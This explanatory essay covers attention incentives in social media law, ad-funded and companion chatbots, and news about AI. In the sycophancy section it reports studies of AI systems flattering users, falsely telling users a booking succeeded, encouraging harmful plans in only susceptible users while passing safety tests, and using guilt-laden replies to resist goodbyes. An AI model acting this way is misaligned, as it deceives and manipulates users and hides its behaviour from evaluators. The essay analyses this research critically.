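The KIDS Act would go further by setting a minimum age of 15 for opening an account, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. Children from 13 could use a "mini account" that a parent creates, with limited contacts and at most an hour a day. Under-13s could watch only child-friendly videos, through a tool their parents control. This proposal also needs the support of the Parliament and member states.

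A cap that the service enforces should reduce use of that service more than a reminder with a passcode, provided children don't get round the age checks or move to other apps. It could also help children who stay on an app only because their friends do, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Those students were adults, though, so their answers don't show what 14-year-olds want. A child who relies on distant friends could also lose more than she gains from a cap.

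### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

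Her lawyers had to get round Section 230, a 1996 law that shields internet companies from responsibility for what other people post. They therefore based their case on design features such as autoplay rather than on particular videos, arguing that these features led to longer and less intentional use. Throughout the trial, the companies questioned whether design can be separated from content. Their doubt is reasonable, because autoplay would hold nobody's attention if the next video were always dull. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

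The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies filed appeals in July. The verdict is one jury's conclusion about one person, and "a substantial factor" need not be the only or main cause. Meta took in $6 million about every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the verdict matters mostly because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

### State feed laws and free speech

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that prohibit platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s without a parent's consent. Both laws define these broadly as feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user. Teenagers can still see a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Unlike a time limit, the laws change the feed itself, whether or not the teenager chooses it.

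Technology companies object that ranking posts is a form of speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for content. The court expressly left open whether this also applies when an algorithm responds only to how users behave.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rules in California's law. The court held that NetChoice, the trade association challenging the law, had not shown that the rules were unconstitutional in general, because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about that algorithm. The court did block a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default.

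The companies' two main defences conflict, because a company that calls its feed an expression of its own views strengthens its claim to free speech but weakens its claim that it merely passes on what others post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech.

### Why few laws address outrage or polarisation

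The DSA lists harm to civic discourse and elections among the risks large platforms must assess. But a regulator that wanted to reduce outrage would have to decide which posts were too angry, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. In the United States, a law requiring platforms to demote hostile political posts would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Laws about autoplay or personalisation are easier to defend because they apply whatever the posts are about.

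The evidence gives lawmakers another reason for caution. Turning off autoplay reduced viewing in one experiment, but no experiment has shown that switching an ordinary feed to chronological order makes Americans like the other party more. The state laws might still reduce outrage as a side effect, since adults on Twitter saw less anger in their chronological feeds. Nobody has yet shown the same for teenagers, many of whom use apps where posts from friends matter much less.

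## Do AI assistants have the same incentive to hold attention?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts from a user's request, which makes it more like a search engine than a feed. But the company behind it could still gain from keeping the user in the conversation after they have their answer, depending on how it earns money and what it trains its model to achieve.

### Who pays for the answers

A company that sells monthly subscriptions gets the same fee from someone who asks one question a day as from someone who chats all evening, but the second person costs it more in computing power. It therefore has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. But it needs people to renew, so it has an incentive to please them.

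Advertising changes the incentive to hold attention. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October they had reached 89 countries and the system had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. People on the Free and Go plans see the advertisements and those who pay for Plus or Pro do not, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026), so OpenAI runs the same assistant on two business models.

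ChatGPT's advertising revenue is still small by the standards of social media. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and its advertisements were earning about $1 a year for each of them. Meta earned about $16.50 in one quarter for each of its daily users. Daily users are more active than weekly ones, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but OpenAI has room to increase its advertising revenue. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes visual advertisements, introduced in October, that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. These fill time that users already spend waiting, but longer conversations would also create more space for advertisements.

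An assistant may not need long conversations to sell advertising, though. OpenAI points out that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. A shop would presumably pay more to reach someone who has just asked which jacket to buy than someone looking at pictures of her friends. That would give an assistant less incentive than a feed to hold attention.

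Advertising also creates a different temptation, to slant answers towards advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation to find relevant advertisements. The stated benefit is that a slow advertisement can't delay a reply. The separation may also make it harder for advertisers to influence what ChatGPT recommends, but it doesn't affect how long OpenAI wants its free users to stay.

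Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot with a personality, are the closest to feeds. Many of them earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) argues that longer use helps with all three. People spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT, according to an estimate cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Someone who wants company has no obvious point at which to stop, unlike someone planning a renovation, who can stop when she has a plan.

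### How training on approval rewards flattery

Developers improve a language model partly by having people judge its answers and training it to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. This can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, even if nobody at the company wants it.

Suppose Ruth cancelled on her brother an hour before his concert and asks a chatbot whether he is right to be annoyed. The chatbot could reply that she was looking after herself and did nothing wrong, or that he has a point and she should apologise. The table gives invented ratings from 100 users in her position, 60 of whom hope for reassurance and 40 of whom want a frank opinion.

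| Users | Flattering answer | Frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who hope for reassurance | 90% approve → 54 | 40% approve → 24 |
| 40 who want a frank opinion | 40% approve → 16 | 80% approve → 32 |
| **Total thumbs-up** | **70** | **56** |

A model trained on these ratings will learn to flatter, even if every user rated the answers sincerely. If it also learned to distinguish the two groups of users, it could raise its total to 54 + 32 = 86 thumbs-up by flattering the first group and being frank with the second.

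A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user is giving an opinion of the answer. Critics of engagement-based ranking often recommend asking people what they think, but here those opinions cause the problem. Ruth rates the reply seconds after reading it, before she can know whether her brother will still be speaking to her next week.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The company admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

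In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets and sometimes met an error. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

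In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The same strategy would earn 86 thumbs-up in the example, and it is hard to detect because nearly every conversation looks fine.

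Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, not how often real assistants behave this way. But real assistants can pick up hints too, especially if they remember a user's earlier conversations.

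### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. Users who say goodbye tell a companion app explicitly that they want to leave, which they don't do with a feed.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with an AI companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. They counted a reply to the goodbye as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss or implied that they needed permission to go. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth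 app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none.

Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave. It is less clear that the other companies built these responses into their apps on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues think the responses are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after such short conversations. But a language model playing a clingy character might produce them without being told to, particularly on apps where users invent the characters.

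The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In their experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six responses at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's response to the goodbye | Average extra time | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
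| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. The hint worked by making people curious, much as hateful posts attracted clicks from people who found them less entertaining. Anger led people to send more messages, apparently because some stayed to tell the chatbot off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In about 75% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely.

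The largest effect was only 82 seconds, after a single conversation with a chatbot that participants had not chosen. It could be larger for someone who has talked to the same companion for months, or smaller for someone who has learned to ignore the tactics. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot's messages were coercive or needy. A company that judged the tactics by minutes of use might therefore keep ones that drive customers away.

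### A month with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, studied dependence by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, versus 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Talking may take longer than typing, so the difference of about half a minute between the two voices is a better measure of what expressiveness added.

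The people who used ChatGPT most ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have chatted more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it also can't show how they would have fared without one.

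The randomised comparisons are less alarming. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people using text. Those who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who could discuss anything, though they were also slightly lonelier. These results also need some caution, because the voice affected how long people chatted, and comparing people with equal use therefore loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

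Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and average dependence was low. This gives little support to the idea that a general assistant captures ordinary users' time the way a feed does. The study provides little evidence about companion apps, which more than 70% of the participants had never used. The criticism that feeds capture users' time applies most clearly to these apps, because companies gain from longer use and some chatbots discourage people from leaving.

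### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant could also affect Ruth's autonomy without taking much of her time, by giving her bad reasons to act on. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong, but the models answered, on average, that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

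The researchers had picked only cases where people disapproved, so the result doesn't mean that the models misjudge half of all disputes. But when answering more general requests for advice, the models also endorsed users' actions more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a sycophantic or a frank reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a frank chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the frank one.

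| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The second experiment was more realistic, and its effects were smaller. One possible reason for these effects is that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A friend who knew Ruth's brother might bring up his point of view without being asked, but a chatbot has only her account.

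Every participant saw a reply from AI, so some of the difference may come from the frank version making people more critical of themselves. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check who later apologised. They also couldn't know who was right in the real conflicts, so some people may have had good reason not to apologise.

Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use it again. Removing advertisements from chatbots would therefore not remove the incentive to flatter. Subscriptions discourage a company from supplying harmful content only if people notice the harm and pay less as a result. If they prefer the answers that make them less willing to resolve a quarrel, a company funded by subscriptions also has a reason to supply those answers.

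### Outrage without an audience

A private chat has none of the likes, shares and onlookers that help outrage spread on social media. If Ruth tells a chatbot that the landlord in the video she shared is a monster, her friends won't see where she stands, and nobody can pass her comment on. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain they were right in their own conflicts. A chatbot like that might do the same for Ruth's view of the landlord, but the study did not measure anger.

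When people use language models to write for the public, the text has an audience to win over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models to do this. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions of a message and 20 simulated readers chose which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the preferred versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts.

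In the social media task, this version of Qwen beat the original in 57.5% of contests. The share of its posts containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The paper reports this rise of about three percentage points as an increase of 188.6%. In Llama, the other model, the same training reduced the share from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The election task is more relevant to outrage, because El and Zou counted populist rhetoric such as warnings about "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". The share of messages containing it rose after training, from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Across all three tasks, harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of behaviour despite instructions to stay truthful, but most of the changes were small.

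The readers were also simulated, by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou tested only Llama's product descriptions on real people, who preferred the trained version 56% of the time. Training a model on millions of real likes might produce a stronger effect, since the model would learn what makes actual people react. People would see its output in their feeds, so this is better understood as a new source of feed content than as a harm of private chats.

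### Polarisation could go either way

A chatbot trained on user approval might tell both Democrats and Republicans that their own party is right. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to do this with simulated users. If real assistants did the same, the two sides could become more confident in opposite opinions while using the same product.

A chatbot that agrees with people may not change their opinions much. When researchers gave people one-sided recommendations on a site that looked like YouTube, most of their opinions barely moved. A chatbot could be more persuasive than a video because it can respond to the reasons a person gives. To increase out-group animosity, it would still need to make people think worse of the other party, not just better of their own views.

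Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs by responding to a person's reasons. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's minds. An ordinary assistant may rarely try to do so, especially if its company trains it on thumbs-up ratings, which may discourage it from contradicting users.

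Correcting a belief may also leave dislike of the other party unchanged, just as X's algorithm changed opinions without clearly changing feelings about the parties. A direct test would randomly assign supporters of both parties to a sycophantic or a frank assistant for several weeks, then compare how warmly they rate each party.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the document commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep that commitment, OpenAI would have to decide which time benefits a user, and it can't tell that from the length of a conversation.

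In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

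The new text also warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a user asks for help with an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she might regret sending it, but it should not treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. This is close to the distinction between an impulsive and a reflective self, and it avoids overruling the user for her own good. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers the new document similar in practice to the old one.

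The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledges that training can accidentally produce different behaviour. It tests its models for sycophancy, among other things. Such tests are useful, but the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

### The states' lawsuits

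On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main accusation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

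All but one of the eight states suing OpenAI have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. Florida had already sued in June. California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

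These are allegations, and the one about engagement may be difficult to prove. Training on approval can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it, which is how OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update it withdrew. The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI knew a model was flattering people and kept it because the flattery increased use. The accusation about safety claims doesn't require such evidence. OpenAI may also find it harder than a social media platform to argue that it only passes on what other people post, because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

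## Does competition for attention distort news about AI and news delivered by AI?

News organisations also compete for attention, and critics say this makes their coverage of AI more alarming than the facts justify. People who ask an assistant such as ChatGPT for the news may get an answer that is wrong or slanted. Either complaint could be true without the other, so they need separate evidence.

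### What makes people click on a headline

Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained data from 22,743 randomised tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Many varied only the picture, so the main analysis covers 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

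In an Upworthy headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word such as "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word such as "beautiful" lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about 3 clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. No reader would notice the difference, but a website that tests every headline and keeps the one with the most clicks will tend to become gloomier. Negative words did better even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

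The results for particular emotions fit the critics' account less well. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, those associated with fear lowered them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. Moral language also lowered clicks, although posts with moral-emotional words tend to be shared more on social media. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, while sharing is public and people care how it makes them look. A headline about AI wiping out humanity might therefore get fewer clicks on a publisher's own site but still spread on a feed.

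Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a headline containing "awful" may have differed from the alternatives in other ways. The tests ended more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and the analysis did not separate out stories about AI.

### How alarming is coverage of AI?

*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, argues that advertising gives journalists a financial reason to sensationalise AI, and that they skip practical concerns such as privacy and write about human extinction and mass unemployment. It attributes this to feeds that reward fear and outrage. But the essay does not test this link, and fear did not increase clicks at Upworthy.

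Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, provide a partial test. They collected 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects that 12 major English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models classified the tone of each article and identified the lesson it conveyed.

| Share of articles with a negative tone | About AI | Not about AI |
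|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from the other regions, but they were less negative than the same newspapers' articles on other subjects. If competition for attention had made journalists especially alarmist about AI, their articles about it should have been more negative than their other articles. Competition could still make all news more negative, including news about AI.

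However, the comparison articles are not a fair sample of the news. They all came from a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", which also returned stories about Air India.

North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' tone, and they conclude that general negativity in the region explains most of it. That conclusion may go too far. An article can be negative because it describes a danger of AI, and adjusting for tone then removes some of the concern they were trying to measure.

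Extinction does not dominate the coverage either. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed 31,252 freely available articles from six countries and found that about 40% reported some harm from AI. Among the American articles that reported harm, 37% mentioned economic, social or environmental harm, while only 20% mentioned failures of AI safety, a category that ranges from unreliable chatbots to the end of civilisation.

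Promotional stories also compete for attention. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that coverage has become more critical but still promotes technological progress. A report that AI has cured a disease can attract as many readers as a warning about AI. Positive words slightly reduced clicks at Upworthy, so such a story would presumably have to attract readers by surprising them. Commercial pressure isn't the only influence on tone. The same review cites a study which found that Chinese state-aligned media emphasised national pride and almost never mentioned risks.

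There is less evidence about feeds. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small. The experiment that found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed did not analyse posts about AI separately. Feeds may plausibly favour alarming posts about AI over measured ones, but they might equally favour overly enthusiastic ones, and both ideas are conjectures for now.

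### Does the coverage explain why people worry?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of Americans recruited at random, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of the gap depends on the question. Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, while 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University offered no such middle answer and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

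Quinnipiac also found in September 2026 that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about what AI "could potentially" do, and someone can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. The 38% who were very concerned are a safer estimate of how many take the danger seriously.

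In a September poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

None of this shows that sensational coverage caused the worry. People may be reacting to what AI companies do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown and that data centres have become an issue in major political races. They also interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job. He may be wrong, but he could have come to expect this without reading exaggerated headlines.

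In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so people may have been reacting to the technology itself. But news about AI also reached many more people at that time, and the surveys can't separate the two effects.

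Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened (Gallup, 2026). Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Publishers wanted clicks throughout those years, so that alone cannot explain the reversal, though it may still have magnified whatever was in the news.

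Attitudes to AI are more positive abroad. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Diego-Rosell (2026), writing for Gallup in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in Western countries. This roughly matches the regional differences in coverage that Piper and Pearman found. Negative coverage may make readers more pessimistic about AI, or newspapers may be catering to pessimism their readers already feel.

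To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to read either alarming or measured reports of the same events for several weeks, then ask how worried they were about AI. Adding a third group that read promotional reports would test whether hype changes opinion as much as alarm does.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Democrats and Republicans worried about AI almost equally in 2025, as Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported. Since then a gap has opened:

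| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

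The June figures come from YouGov (2026) and those on serious risks from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two questions about speed show party gaps of 5 and 22 points, four months apart, but these gaps aren't directly comparable because different pollsters asked the questions of differently recruited people. Only Pew's two rows repeat the same question, and there the gap grew from 1 point to 7.

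Party leaders are an obvious explanation for the partisan divide over AI companies. A survey of company reputations reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024. Two years later, Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats hardly favourably at all. During that time, Donald Trump returned to office and favoured deregulating AI. Supporters of each party could have learned their side's position from its leaders, without an algorithm's influence.

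Right-wing and left-wing news outlets also emphasise different dangers of AI. Allaham and colleagues took 7,893 American articles that reported harms from AI and sorted them by the political leaning of the website. Right-wing sites mentioned the misuse of AI in 43% of these articles, compared with 36% for left-wing sites. They mentioned economic, social or environmental harm in 26%, compared with 37% for left-wing sites. Right-wing sites warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing sites warned that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media".

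Such stories turn a worry about technology into one about political opponents, and posts that mention opponents tend to get shared more, which may give publishers a reason to write them. But Allaham and colleagues did not measure clicks or shares, and only about 460 of the articles came from the sites they classed as right-wing. The writers may also have written these stories simply because they believe them.

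Supporters of the two parties still agree on much about AI. About eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. When the AP-NORC poll asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Where the parties' supporters disagree, they disagree about policy, and the polls don't show that AI has made them dislike each other more.

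### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The test involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages and used the free versions of the assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters' journalists rated each answer on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, context and whether it distinguished opinion from fact.

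| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
| Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure of 45%. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts its rate of significant issues at 76%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%, so the headline figure describes none of the assistants very well. For sourcing issues alone, the EBU and BBC report puts Gemini's rate at 72% and each of the others' below 25%.

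Some sourcing errors, such as missing citations, are an inconvenience, but false attributions can be worse. If Ruth asks an AI assistant about her city's new bus fares and it invents a price and credits it to the BBC, she may blame the BBC when the driver charges her more.

The journalists had some reason to be strict, because they were judging products that use their employers' work and may take their readers. They also did not rate posts from feeds or articles by other journalists in the same way. The study therefore shows that the assistants made many mistakes, but not whether someone who relies on them would be worse informed than someone who scrolls through feeds. The EBU and BBC noted some progress since an earlier BBC study in February 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models, so the error rates may now be lower. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue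 the research on a rolling basis.

Most of these errors don't look like the result of competition for attention, because an outdated answer or a broken link gives nobody a reason to keep reading. The likelier exceptions are over-confident tone and excessive sensitivity to the wording of a question, including sycophancy, which are listed in a toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study. If Ruth asks why the mayor is ruining the city, a sycophantic assistant might accept that he is and explain how. The error rates don't show how often assistants do this.

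### How many people ask a chatbot for news

In 2025, 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for it, according to figures cited in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error*. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 surveys, 54% of people got news from social media and video networks. The populations differ slightly, but feeds evidently reached far more people.

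*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults had turned to chatbots for information before the midterm elections, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. That figure is higher at least partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI.

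### Would AI answers be calmer than a feed?

There are good reasons to expect an AI assistant's account of the news to be less sensational than a feed's. It doesn't have to compete with other headlines for a click, because the user has already asked the question. It also doesn't show how many people liked an angry comment. A summary could combine a left-wing and a right-wing report of the same event, even if the reader would have clicked on only one of them.

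But the assistant gets its facts from articles written to attract clicks, and it may repeat their emphasis too. A sycophantic assistant could also slant the same story differently for a Democrat and a Republican.

The EBU and BBC study can't settle whether AI will calm or inflame the news, because it measured mistakes and not sensationalism or partisan hostility. A direct test would assign people at random to get their news from an assistant, a ranked feed or a newspaper's front page. It would need to record how angry and one-sided the material was and, after a few weeks, how much people knew and how warmly they felt toward the other party. Without such a comparison, either prediction is conjecture.

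### What lost readers could do to headlines

If an AI assistant tells Ruth the new bus fares, she doesn't need to visit the newspaper that reported them. The newspaper then loses the chance to show her an advertisement or sell her a subscription. Whether this leads to more clickbait depends on which readers the newspaper loses and how it earns money from the rest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper gets 100,000 visits a month from search engines and 100,000 from feeds. Clickbait headlines would increase visits from feeds by 10% but put off 15% of search visitors, who want a plain answer.

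| | Gain from feeds | Loss from search | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before people ask assistants | +10,000 | −15,000 | −5,000 |
| After assistants take half the search visits | +10,000 | −7,500 | +2,500 |

At first the newspaper does better with plain headlines. Once AI assistants have taken half of its search visitors, it does better with clickbait, because it has lost the readers who used to penalise it for exaggerating. Its standards and owner have not changed.

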